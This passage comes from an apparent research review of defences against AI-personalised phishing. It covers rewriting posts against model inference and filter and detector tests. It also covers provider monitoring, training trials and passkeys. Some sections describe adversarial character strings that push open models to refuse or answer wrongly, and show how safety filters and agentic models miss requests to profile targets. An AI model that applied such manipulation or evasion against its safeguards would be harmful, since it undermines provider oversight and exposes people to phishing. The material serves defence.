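- **Narrowing the audience** keeps strangers from reading posts at all, as long as the people on the approved list are who they claim to be.
- **Deleting old posts** leaves less material for guesses that draw on a long history. It also makes a pseudonymous account harder to link to a named one. It doesn't help much against an attacker who needs only one subject for a message and can find it in the latest ten posts.
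- **Delaying posts about travel** spoils the timing. An attacker who wants a current event would look at the last week or two, so a holiday posted a month late is already stale. The delay also hides when someone is away and hard to reach, which would be a good time to impersonate them to colleagues.
- **Leaving out other people** protects them as well as the author. A sister's name gives an attacker a believable sender for a message to the author, and the author's name gives one for a message to the sister.

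Keeping work and personal accounts separate also helps. Czybik and colleagues' system and Maroni's both started from an email address, so people are harder to find if their address and usual username don't appear on any personal page. Czybik and colleagues specifically recommend limiting information that can be linked to an email address.

### What friends and old copies still reveal

Even when someone is careful about what they post, friends and relatives can reveal personal details about them by posting a birthday greeting, tagging them in a photograph or listing them as a sister. The person can ask for a post to be taken down, but often can't remove it themselves. A friend's public contact list can also reveal a connection that the person has hidden.

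Platforms also add details to users' posts. Peng and colleagues include the posting time and the region of the user's IP address among the clues that public posts can carry. People commonly check each post before publishing it, but this misses facts that emerge only from several posts together, which are the focus of Peng and colleagues' benchmark.

Deleting a post does not remove copies that scrapers, archives or other users have already made. The order against ProAPIs requires the companies to destroy the data they hold, but customers who bought some of it may still have copies. Deletion protects best against attackers who haven't started collecting posts.

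### Rewriting by hand

To reword a post so that it reveals less, people first have to know what it gives away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 US adults could tell. Each person read four short comments from the SynthPAI dataset and judged which of eight attributes a model could infer from each one, with one right answer per comment. Participants identified the right attribute 67% of the time when it was location and 21% of the time when it was occupation. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time. Only 8% of participants identified the right attribute in all four comments.

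The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked people to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. People succeeded with 28% of their rewrites. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded with half of the comments. A privacy tool called Rescriber, which looks for explicit personal details, found something to change in 78% of the comments. Its rewrites succeeded in 24% of those cases when it replaced the detail with a placeholder and in 12% when it used a vaguer term.

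ChatGPT succeeded on about half of only 32 comments, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The figure for people is more precise but probably too high, because someone writing a real post wouldn't have the answer in front of them and would have other posts that might reveal the same thing.

Wang and colleagues studied the approaches people used in 124 of the rewrites. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, and some rewrites used more than one approach.

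| Approach | Rewrites | Stopped the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 74 | 27 (37%) |
| Leaving something out | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| Making the meaning ambiguous | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 7 (58%) |

The percentages are inflated because the researchers chose similar numbers of successes and failures where they could. The gap between rephrasing and the other approaches is more reliable. Rephrasing was the most popular approach and the least effective, since it usually left the clue in place. One participant reworded a comment about driving people around, but the new version still described giving them rides, and the model still inferred that its author was a taxi driver.

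Another comment mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", but the comment still pointed to Munich because few famous palaces have that ghost. After a participant also changed "monarch" to "man" and dropped the word "ornate", the model could no longer identify Munich.

### Rewriting with a model as the opponent

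Staab and colleagues, who ran the 2023 Reddit study, later proposed adversarial anonymisation, a method that finds such leftover clues automatically. One model tries to infer personal attributes from a text, as an attacker would. A second model uses those inferences to rewrite the text, and the two steps repeat.

*AgentStealth* (2025), which uses a similar method, gives an example. The original text included the phrase "travelling with my husband", so the attacking model concluded that the writer was married. The next version said "travelling with a partner", which still implied a relationship. A later version discussed relationships only in general terms, and the attacking model found no reference to personal experience, but the rewriting had also removed the writer's own story.

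Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the rewriting more precise in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. Their method, TRACE, also gives the rewriting model a list of the words that mattered most to the guess and the attacking model's step-by-step reasoning from clue to conclusion. TRACE identifies those words from a small model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word influences what the model produces next.

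The table shows how often GPT-4o, acting as the attacker, correctly inferred attributes from two sets of synthetic comments. The first set comes from Staab and colleagues' 2023 study.

| Text the attacker read | 2023 comments | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial anonymisation, GPT-3.5 rewriting | 39.1% | 45.9% |
| TRACE, GPT-3.5 rewriting | 28.4% | 40.7% |
| Adversarial anonymisation, GPT-4o rewriting | 25.7% | 41.9% |
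| TRACE, GPT-4o rewriting | 26.7% | 33.9% |

Both methods did much better than only masking names and places. In tests by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4, acting as the attacker, was still 56% and 62% accurate on the two sets after a Microsoft tool had masked the text. TRACE beat the older method in three of the four comparisons, but its advantage disappeared on the 2023 comments when a stronger model did the rewriting.

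Yan and colleagues had a model score the rewritten texts for preserved meaning, readability and absence of invented content. With GPT-3.5 rewriting, TRACE gave more privacy than the older method but scored much lower on quality, at 80.8% against 91.7%. With GPT-4o rewriting, TRACE did slightly worse on both measures for the comments tested. Its quality score was 86.7% against 88.3%, and the model guessing personal details was right 26.7% of the time against 25.7%. The paper reports a large gain in privacy for a small loss of quality, but it seems to pair the GPT-4o quality scores with the guessing accuracies from the GPT-3.5 rewrites.

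Rewriting hides some attributes much better than others. These are the results for TRACE when Llama 2, an older open model, was the attacker:

| Attribute | Original | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 73.6% | 6.9% |
| Place of birth | 83.8% | 15.0% |
| Occupation | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| Relationship status | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Age | 36.4% | 23.6% |
| Income | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Gender | 79.3% | 52.8% |
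| Education | 16.0% | 14.7% |

Location and occupation, which are among the more useful facts for a phisher, became hard to infer. The 52.8% accuracy for gender is close to chance, so it does not mean the defence failed. Income has only a few bands, so a model can also guess many of those correctly.

A rewritten text may still help an attacker narrow down personal details about its author. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, one of three guesses was correct 56.4% of the time on text rewritten with TRACE. Stronger attacking models may also detect clues that GPT-4o missed. The tests covered short synthetic comments, not the photographs and long posting histories on a typical account.

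### Making a model refuse

The second part of Yan and colleagues' defence, RPS, leaves the text as it is and adds a short string of characters to the end. A program tries many random changes to the string and keeps those that make a model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal, such as "I cannot". The program needs the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, so Yan and colleagues could apply RPS only to open models.

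Four such models were between 41% and 57% accurate with no defence. Their accuracy fell to between 0% and 6.5% with the added string, and to below 5% when TRACE had also rewritten the text. If an attacker guessed at random whenever a model refused, the success rate against the combined defence was 13% to 16%. Another open model, Qwen2.5, tended to answer rather than refuse, so the researchers used a string that pushed it towards a wrong answer. This cut its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%.

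Strings can work on models other than the ones they were tuned on. One tuned on three Llama models cut the accuracy of a fourth model from 54.1% to zero. However, the fourth was also a Llama model, and someone writing a post can't know which model an attacker will use.

RPS barely changes a post's meaning by the researchers' measure, with a similarity of about 98% between the original and defended text. But that measure doesn't cover whether people would want an odd string of characters at the end of a holiday post. An attacker who notices the string can also delete it. Rewriting is less effective in these tests but more practical, because a model can't read a clue that has been removed from the text.

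### Removing the posts that gave the answer away

GraphProfiler records which posts each guess relied on, so Khan and colleagues could test the effect of deleting those posts. They chose 30 Reddit users and 30 invented SynthPAI users about whom the system had guessed correctly, deleted the posts it had cited, rebuilt its notes from what remained and had it guess again. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen posts from the same users.

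| Correct guesses | Real Reddit users | SynthPAI users |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 100% | 100% |
| After removing random posts | 88.3% | 80.9% |
| After removing cited posts | 73.3% | 66.4% |

Accuracy before deletion was 100% because the researchers selected only people whose attributes the system had got right. Some of those guesses were probably lucky, and a second attempt would have got a few wrong even with nothing deleted. This may be why removing a handful of random posts from a long Reddit history seemed to cut accuracy by almost 12 points. A better measure of the benefit is therefore how much more accuracy fell when cited posts were removed instead of random ones, which was about 15 points in both groups.

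That is a modest gain, but removing the cited posts from a Reddit history reduced its measured similarity to the original by only 2.8 points, compared with 9.3 points for the shorter SynthPAI histories. The Reddit test covered only age and sex. About half of the guesses about sex would be right even if every clue were gone, so the fall in accuracy understates how much information the deletion removed.

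Most guesses still held after posts were deleted or rewritten, because other posts revealed the same thing. Khan and colleagues suggest repeating the process, with a new check after each round of changes. Their method could help people clean up old accounts, though users would first have to let a model profile them.

### Whether less information means less risk

The evidence suggests that revealing slightly less may not make people safer, because an attacker may need only 10 to 15 posts to find a subject for a message. Cutting an account from 400 posts to 40 makes a reliable profile harder to build but still leaves more than enough for one convincing email.

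In the Braunschweig experiment, people with little public information clicked on tailored emails about as often as people with a medium amount, but the researchers couldn't send tailored emails to people with none. Whether people have any usable information online may matter much more than how much they have.

That comparison is limited evidence that cleaning up a social-media account helps, because the information came mostly from work-related web pages. Having nothing online also does not stop generic phishing.

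For most people, a more realistic aim than having nothing online is to remove the details that would make a false message believable, such as the names of people they trust, current plans and links between work and personal accounts. This advice is an inference from how attackers use posts.

Neither the experiments on rewriting and deletion nor the study by Czybik and colleagues shows whether removing information prevents successful attacks. The experiments measured what models could infer, without sending anyone a phishing message. Czybik and colleagues sent messages but didn't change what was online about anyone.

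An organisation that already runs phishing exercises could test whether cleaning up public accounts protects its staff. It could help a random half of them to do so, wait a few weeks, and then have the same AI system research everyone and send them simulated phishing messages. If cleaning up cut the click rate from 10% to 6%, a trial with about 720 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison should include everyone in both halves, even those about whom the system finds nothing, because leaving nothing to find is part of the benefit of cleaning up.

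## Tests of message filters and AI providers' safeguards

Software can interrupt a phishing attack at two points, even after the attacker has found plenty of personal material. An AI provider can intervene when someone asks a model to research a target or write the message. An email or messaging service can block the message when it arrives, or warn the recipient. Both must avoid stopping honest people. Most published tests give less information about a detector's false-positive rate (the share of legitimate messages or requests it wrongly flags) than about the share of attacks it catches.

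### What a filter can still check

Generic phishing is fairly easy to block once someone has reported it, because later copies contain the same text. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3.8 million phishing emails reported to the APWG between June 2025 and June 2026, and discarded 24% as incomplete or identical to others. Older filters also relied on spelling mistakes and phrases common in known phishing.

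Tailored messages written by a model contain few language errors and little repeated wording for a filter to detect. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared emails that one model had written to the same person, and found that only 20% to 23% of the distinct words in a typical pair appeared in both emails.

Other signals don't depend on wording. A filter can check whether the sender's name matches the address, how long the domain (the part after the @) has existed, and whether the recipient has ever written to that address. It can also look for servers, domains and links that appear in other suspicious messages. In the Braunschweig experiment, the automated system chose each sender from a list of 12 invented people, so each name appeared on an average of about 276 of the 3,310 emails. Czybik and colleagues say that sender names could have been a reliable signal for filtering. But a filter needs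 several messages to detect such a pattern, and an attacker can change the names. If the message comes from a real colleague's hijacked account, the name, domain and prior contact all look right.

Filters also have to check more than the email's text. About 5% of the distinct emails in Park and colleagues' collection had PDFs attached, and these emails tended to be much shorter because the PDF contained the pretext. Nearly two thirds of the PDFs were invoices in a private company's name with a request to get in touch offline, usually by phone. Such a message may contain no links for a filter to check.

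Language models could help filters by identifying who a message claims to be from. GPT-5.1 did this very accurately on a sample of Park and colleagues' emails (F1 of 0.98). A filter could then compare the claimed sender with the domain the message came from, although the study didn't test this.

### The filter that flagged one email

Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. This result can't come from ordinary delivery, because the university had exempted the researchers' server from filtering. They don't explain how they ran the check, but they may have put copies of the emails through the system separately or recorded its verdicts without letting it block anything. No group in the experiment had 3,949 people, though the figure is close to the 4,010 people on whom they timed the automated system.

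The filter read stored copies of the messages, so it couldn't check the server that sent them. The links also led to a harmless training page, so a system that opens links would have found no malware or fake login. The result is good evidence that this filter didn't recognise the wording, but weaker evidence that it would have let a real campaign through. A test of one university's system can't establish BIFOLD's claim that current defences are not equipped for automated threats of this kind.

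Heiding and colleagues had no exemption from email filtering, yet their volunteers' email services blocked none of the 51 AI-written emails. In pilot tests, however, email services had blocked several old phishing emails from a public archive, and the delivery notices gave the content, not the sending domain, as the reason. This suggests that the services blocked the old emails because their wording was familiar.

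None of the 51 emails was blocked, but a sample this small is compatible with a true blocking rate of up to about 6%. A small campaign also gives filters little chance to detect a reused domain or server, which would show up more clearly across thousands of emails.

### Language models as detectors

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each email was to be suspicious. An email that scored 50 or more counted as flagged. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

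| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-written, for the volunteers | 51 | 51 | 8 |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 250 | 46 |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 43 | 37 |

The abstract gives Claude's result as 97.25% detection accuracy with no false positives. The 97.25% is the share of phishing emails that Claude caught (353 of 363), not its accuracy across all emails. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, since a detector that flagged every email would have been right 95% of the time.

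Claude caught all of the tailored emails. The ten emails it missed were all in the ordinary phishing group, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. Some of the ordinary emails came from a 2007 collection that mixed phishing with spam, so a few of the missed emails may have been advertising that wasn't especially suspicious.

The perfect score on AI-written emails is less impressive than it looks. All 301 came from the same set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than emails from 301 different attackers would be. Claude often mentioned the sender's address or other sender details when explaining its suspicions, so it might do worse on a message from a hijacked account.

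In one test, GPT-4o caught 96 of 363 phishing emails (26%). *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports accuracy above 90% in tests of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. A claim that AI can detect phishing therefore means little unless it specifies the model, the emails and the question the model was asked.

In a test with 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues found that models caught more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. They reported that this didn't increase false positives, but also that one model, Mistral, wrongly flagged many legitimate emails when asked whether they were suspicious. Only five of the 20 emails were legitimate, too few to settle whether the change in question increases false positives.

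*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes two other detectors with high scores. One was trained only on classic phishing and harmless emails but still reached an F1 of 0.91 on 333 AI-written spear-phishing emails. The other identified 98.96% of AI-written phishing emails. However, a filter that mainly recognises AI writing would be a mistake, because many people now use AI to write legitimate emails.

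*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* found that attackers could exploit weaknesses in detectors based on language models, including with messages in several languages. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that badly configured AI agents that handle email can fail more than 97% of the time.

### False alarms when phishing is rare

Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but 18 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector with a false-positive rate of f has a (1 − f)¹⁸ chance of flagging none of 18 legitimate emails. That chance is 83% if f is 1% and 40% if f is 5%. It falls to 5% when f is 15.3%, so by the usual 95% standard the true rate could be as high as about 15%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 legitimate emails with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take nearly 3,000.

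Such small differences matter because most email is legitimate. In the test, 95% of the emails were phishing, but Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% for email in general. Tailored phishing must be even rarer. The table shows what would happen to 100,000 emails if a detector caught 97.25% of phishing.

| Phishing emails in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms at a 1% rate | Share of flags that are right | False alarms at a 0.1% rate | Share of flags that are right |
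|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 973 | 990 | 50% | 99 | 91% |
| 100 | 97 | 999 | 9% | 100 | 49% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 9% |

With a 1% false-positive rate, half of the flagged emails are legitimate even if phishing is as common as estimated. If only 1 email in 10,000 is phishing, 99% of the flagged emails are legitimate. Someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would see a false alarm every other day, and would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

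False alarms also weaken the case that AI screening pays for itself. Heiding and colleagues compare the price of the model with the losses it prevents, but leave out the time people spend checking legitimate emails flagged by mistake. At a 1% false-alarm rate, screening 1,000 legitimate emails would flag about ten. If an employee on the average US wage spent a minute checking each, that would cost about $5.70, roughly as much as the screening itself. Missing an invoice or job offer because it was flagged could cost far more.

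An organisation can limit the damage from false positives by adding a warning to doubtful emails and blocking only those with other signs of fraud, such as a domain registered the day before. It can also measure the false-positive rate on its own mail before blocking anything, which takes little effort because nearly all of that mail is legitimate.

### Scam warnings in messaging apps

Prior contact is useful for reducing false alarms, and Meta's WhatsApp uses it in a scam warning system. In August 2026 WhatsApp began testing Scam Alert, which looks for signs of a scam in messages from unknown contacts, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026). The detection model runs on the user's phone, so it can scan messages that the company's servers can't. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read them. Users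 can block or report a flagged chat, or mark it as trusted, according to Menon's *WhatsApp tests AI feature to warn users about scams*.

WhatsApp began a wider release of Scam Alerts in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*, describes the feature as optional, so it protects only people who use it. Bell (2026), in *WhatsApp adds 'Scam Alert' feature that can flag fraudulent messages*, confirms that it still relies on an on-device model.

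Checking only strangers' messages makes the arithmetic much more favourable. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are scams, and that strangers send 5,000 of the messages, including all of the scams. A detector that catches 97% of scams and has a 1% false-positive rate would raise 999 false alarms if it checked everything, and 9% of its warnings would be right. If it checked only the strangers, it would catch the same 97 scams with 49 false alarms, and 66% of its warnings would be right. (These figures are invented, and WhatsApp's detector may be better or worse.)

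This leaves messages from a friend's hijacked account unchecked, which is a serious gap because the *Social Phishing* experiment showed how well a friend's name works. Patient attackers can also evade detection. Star Blizzard's first messages were often harmless, so a detector may find nothing wrong with them, and the target may have marked the chat as trusted by the time a link arrives.

### Safety filters on requests to a model

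AI providers can also use a separate model, called a safety filter, to check requests before the main model answers. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three open filters on 1,750 requests for tailored phishing emails. To make these, they wrote 35 requests and had GPT-4 produce 50 variations of each.

The researchers first asked each filter only whether a request was harmful. They then gave it a policy that described this kind of abuse, with three examples. The policy listed four warning signs, including extracting personal context from social media and imitating someone's style, and any one of them was enough to flag a request. In a third version, the filter had to give evidence for each sign before deciding.

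| Filter | Harmful requests caught by default | With the policy | With evidence for each sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 12.1% | 84.3% | 69.0% |

The improvement is large, and it didn't require retraining the filters. Asking for evidence helped WildGuard but made the other two worse.

However, the policy's warning signs described the same components that the researchers had used to build the test requests, such as analysing someone's posts and imitating their style. The results therefore show that a filter can recognise a kind of abuse that someone has already studied and described, but not that it would recognise a new kind.

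Without the policy, the filters were better at catching requests for threatening messages than for friendly ones. ShieldGemma caught 29.6% of requests for messages that frighten the reader. It did worst on requests for natural-looking follow-ups to something the target had done, catching only 5.2%. People in the same researchers' user study found such follow-ups among the least suspicious of the AI-written emails.

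The study's biggest gap is that it gives no false-positive rate for the three filters in the table, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The researchers did make 2,000 harmless requests, by asking GPT-4 to turn old Enron emails into instructions for writing similar ones, and used them to train and test their own detectors.

Requests based on Enron emails are also too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, because an office memo from 2001 has nothing to do with anyone's Instagram posts. The difficult requests come from people who read someone's posts for a good reason, such as a recruiter writing to a candidate, a charity thanking a donor, or a friend planning a birthday message. Several of the policy's warning signs could apply to these requests, and one is enough for a flag.

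The researchers' own detector, a small model trained on these examples, caught 168 of 175 harmful requests and wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless ones. The harmful test requests were probably variations of the same 35 originals as those in the training data, which would make them easier to recognise. Another detector checked requests before they were complete, to catch people who reveal their purpose gradually. It caught 97% of the harmful requests but wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones.

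The models are also old. The researchers wrote their requests for models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the three filters are small models from 2024. GPT-4's built-in safeguards blocked about 18% of the 1,750 requests. The researchers later gave their methods to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so the companies could strengthen their safeguards. The default results are a reason not to use these filters without a policy, but they don't show how often a leading commercial model would refuse such requests in late 2026.

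### Refusals, monitoring and bans

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a model must first recognise the harm. Most of the models that Heiding and colleagues tried refused open requests for phishing, but none refused to research the targets. The researchers think that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent with tools such as web search. They also note that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. Stricter refusals would therefore affect honest users too.

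By monitoring an account's requests over time, a provider can find evidence of abuse that a single request doesn't contain. A request for a friendly email to a researcher looks innocent, but not if the same account has profiled 300 strangers and written to each under a different name. Providers keep records that make such monitoring possible. According to Park and colleagues, OpenAI says it may keep data sent through its API in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with limited exceptions. A short limit protects customers' privacy, but it could make a slow attack harder to reconstruct if nobody notices it while it is under way.

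A monitor also has to distinguish defenders from attackers. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to analyse 2.9 million phishing emails, and a system that reacted to phishing text alone would have flagged their work as a large criminal operation. The user's request is a better guide to intent than the text being analysed.

When monitoring finds abuse, a provider can ban the account, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in several of the cases described earlier. A ban can end a project that depends on one company's model, but the people behind it may open another account or move to a competitor. These controls don't apply to models that people run on their own computers. Providers can make bans more effective by sharing what they learn about an operation, such as its domains and sender names, with email services that can block its messages whichever model wrote them.

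## Trials of training, verification and stronger logins

Some phishing messages get past every filter, so organisations train staff to recognise them. Staff typically take a yearly security course and receive simulated phishing emails, with a short lesson for anyone who clicks. Testing whether this works requires a comparison group that gets no lessons, because click rates depend heavily on the email. If staff click less in December than in January, the December email may have been less convincing.

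### What the large trials found

The most informative trial took place at the health system of the University of California, San Diego. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, whom the health system had randomly divided into five groups. Employees who clicked saw only an error page in one group and a lesson in the other four.

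On average across the trial's ten emails, 13.8% of people in the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% in the trained groups (a difference of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email mattered far more than training. A fake message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

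Such a small reduction does little to keep an attacker out of an organisation. If an attacker sent an average email from the trial to 20 employees, the chance of at least one click would be about 95% without training and 92% with it. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once.

The annual course didn't seem to help either. Employees who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. But everyone was supposed to take the course, so this compares recent training with older training rather than with no training.

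Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reported a trial with 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned them to video lectures, lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training, and later sent each person one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% for trained employees and 9.8% for untrained ones.

The title overstates this result. Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, so the untrained group had only 462 people. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in favour of training to 3.5 points against it, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. An early poster on the same research, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, stated that interactive training increased reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full results, 9.9%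 of people given that training reported the email, compared with 8.9% of the untrained group, a difference that chance could explain.

Some training may do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 801 people in the group offered a voluntary lesson after clicking fell for two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without lessons. The lesson page may have made clicking seem harmless, but the trial didn't establish the cause.

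### Why other studies report larger benefits

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a lesson before returning to work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the training began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months.

Making the lessons compulsory may have helped, but the study had no untrained group. Its 31 email templates had failure rates from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced much of the fall. Tóth and colleagues also say that about 70% of people who failed once didn't fail again, but this doesn't necessarily show that they learned. At the average failure rate of 5.1%, someone who received five more emails would have a 77% chance of avoiding all of them without learning anything.

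Many older studies that favour training were small. The review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists one with 36 participants and another with 40. Researchers have often measured success with a quiz or by asking people to sort genuine emails from fake ones. Like ratings of emails, these tests measure whether people can recognise phishing when asked to look for it, but not whether they would look for it during normal work.

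People also pay more attention to lessons in a study they have volunteered for. Ho and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants spent 15 minutes on training. In San Diego, more than half of the lessons lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24%. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who opened one without finishing it. The lesson may have worked, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. For people given a page to read, completing the lesson made no clear difference, and those who completed several such lessons were more likely to click later.

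### Training for messages without obvious errors

Much phishing advice is to look for spelling mistakes, strange addresses and pressure to act quickly. A language model can avoid spelling mistakes, and tailored messages often work without pressure. In Tóth and colleagues' study, urgent emails were no more successful than others. Emails that appealed to helpfulness, seemed to come from inside the company or contained personal details did slightly better.

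Urgency isn't a reliable warning sign even for people who notice it. In *Engineered Persuasion*, 180 US workers explained why simulated phishing emails had or hadn't convinced them. In 43 comments they said urgency made an email more convincing, and in 39 they said it made one less convincing.

The San Diego results only loosely fit the idea that training works best against familiar tricks. For a fake login warning, the click rate was 3.4% without training and 1.1% with it. For the vacation policy email, which looked like routine office news, the rates were 31.0% and 30.8%. However, training cut the click rate on an equally routine dress code email by about 3 percentage points and had no effect on the rate for the Outlook password message.

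Rozema and Davis's results suggest the opposite. They rated their emails with the NIST Phish Scale. The "hard" emails had few visible errors and suited the workplace, so they are the closest to what a language model would write. People clicked on 15.0% of the hard emails and 7.0% of the easy ones. Training seemed to reduce clicks on hard emails and increase them on easy ones. But only about 170 untrained people can have received a hard email, so this is more a reason for another trial than evidence that training works against tailored phishing.

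The content of a lesson may matter too. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. The researchers estimate that the click and the lesson after it together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

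Lessons that marked the warning signs in the email were associated with slightly more repeat clicking. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson discussed emotions or mental shortcuts, or clearly told people to report suspicious messages. These comparisons are tentative because each campaign paired one email with one lesson, so the emails may account for some of the difference. They still suggest that a list of warning signs is a poor basis for a lesson.

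### Training with personalised examples

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained people on phishing emails built from their own public information and then measured whether they clicked less. Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised phishing to training, but their experiment at Braunschweig measured only how people responded to the phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* recommends comparing generic lessons with lessons tailored to people's jobs.

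The closest test comes from San Diego, where half of the lessons used the email that the person had just clicked on instead of a general example. The average click rate was 12.0% with either kind of lesson. The result is mildly discouraging, although the emails weren't tailored to individuals.

Other researchers have tailored the training to the learner. Help Net Security's *AI might be the answer for better phishing resilience* (2025) describes two studies at the University of Bari, with 480 participants between them, in which a language model wrote the lessons. In the larger study, participants got better at sorting emails, but adapting the tone and examples to each person's profile brought no further improvement.

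Qu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing*, matched lessons to the kinds of suspicious email each person had received. In a pilot with 51 students, the average quiz score was 93% with this training, 85% with a commercial course and 82% with no training. The paper describes an improvement of 20% to 25%, but 93% is about 13% higher than 82%. Neither project tested whether people clicked on fewer phishing emails in their own inboxes.

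### Why a passkey fails on a fake site

A password works for anyone who knows it, so a convincing fake site only has to get the user to type it in. A one-time code sent by text message has the same weakness, because an attacker can pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware key doesn't rely on the user to recognise the site:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, their device creates two linked numbers, called keys. The real site stores the public key, while the private key stays on the device or in a password manager. The device also records the site's web address.
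2. To log in, the site sends the browser a random challenge, and the browser tells the device which address it is connected to.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address. If it finds one, the user approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to sign the challenge, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

A fake site has a different address, even if it differs by only one letter, so the device finds no matching passkey. The fake site can't get round this by forwarding a challenge from the real site, because the browser still reports the address it is visiting. Even a user who is completely fooled has no password or code to hand over. A hardware key works the same way but stores the private key on a small device that plugs into a computer or is tapped against a phone.

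This protection disappears if the real site also accepts a weaker login method. A fake site can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for a password and text-message code instead. Organisations therefore get the full benefit only when they turn off the weaker methods and make account recovery equally strict.

### Evidence on account takeovers

Rozema and Davis cite phishing campaigns in 2022 and 2023, attributed to the criminal group Scattered Spider, that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations. The internet company Cloudflare was among the targets in 2022. Three of its employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, a mistake that training tries to prevent, but the attackers couldn't get in because Cloudflare required hardware keys.

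Google, which then had more than 85,000 employees, said in 2018 that it had no confirmed case of phishing taking over a work account since it began requiring hardware keys in early 2017. In a study of Google accounts published in 2019, text-message codes blocked 76% of targeted attacks, prompts on the user's phone blocked 90%, and hardware keys blocked all of them.

None of this comes from a randomised trial, and Google sells hardware keys. The evidence is still more convincing than the evidence for training, because the attack fails for a clear technical reason that doesn't depend on how well the message is written.

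Official guidance has also moved towards phishing-resistant logins. NIST's 2025 guidelines on digital identity, written mainly for US government services, define three levels of login security. Services must offer a phishing-resistant login at the middle level and require one at the highest. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urges all organisations to adopt such logins.

### What stronger logins do not stop

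A passkey protects only the login. It doesn't stop someone from paying a false invoice through their own bank account, because the real customer is logging in to the real bank. It also doesn't stop people from revealing information in conversation, which is what the recruiters who approached people in Syria hoped for.

Malware on a user's computer can copy the small file that keeps them logged in, which lets an attacker use the account without logging in. Attackers can also persuade a user to give a malicious app access to their account, which the user approves on the real site.

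Attackers can also target the staff who restore lost logins. In 2023 Scattered Spider reportedly got into the systems of the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its IT help desk and posing as an employee. Rozema and Davis put the cost to MGM at about $100 million. Personal details on a professional networking page may be enough to make such a call believable, so a help desk shouldn't accept them as proof of identity.

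### Confirming a request another way

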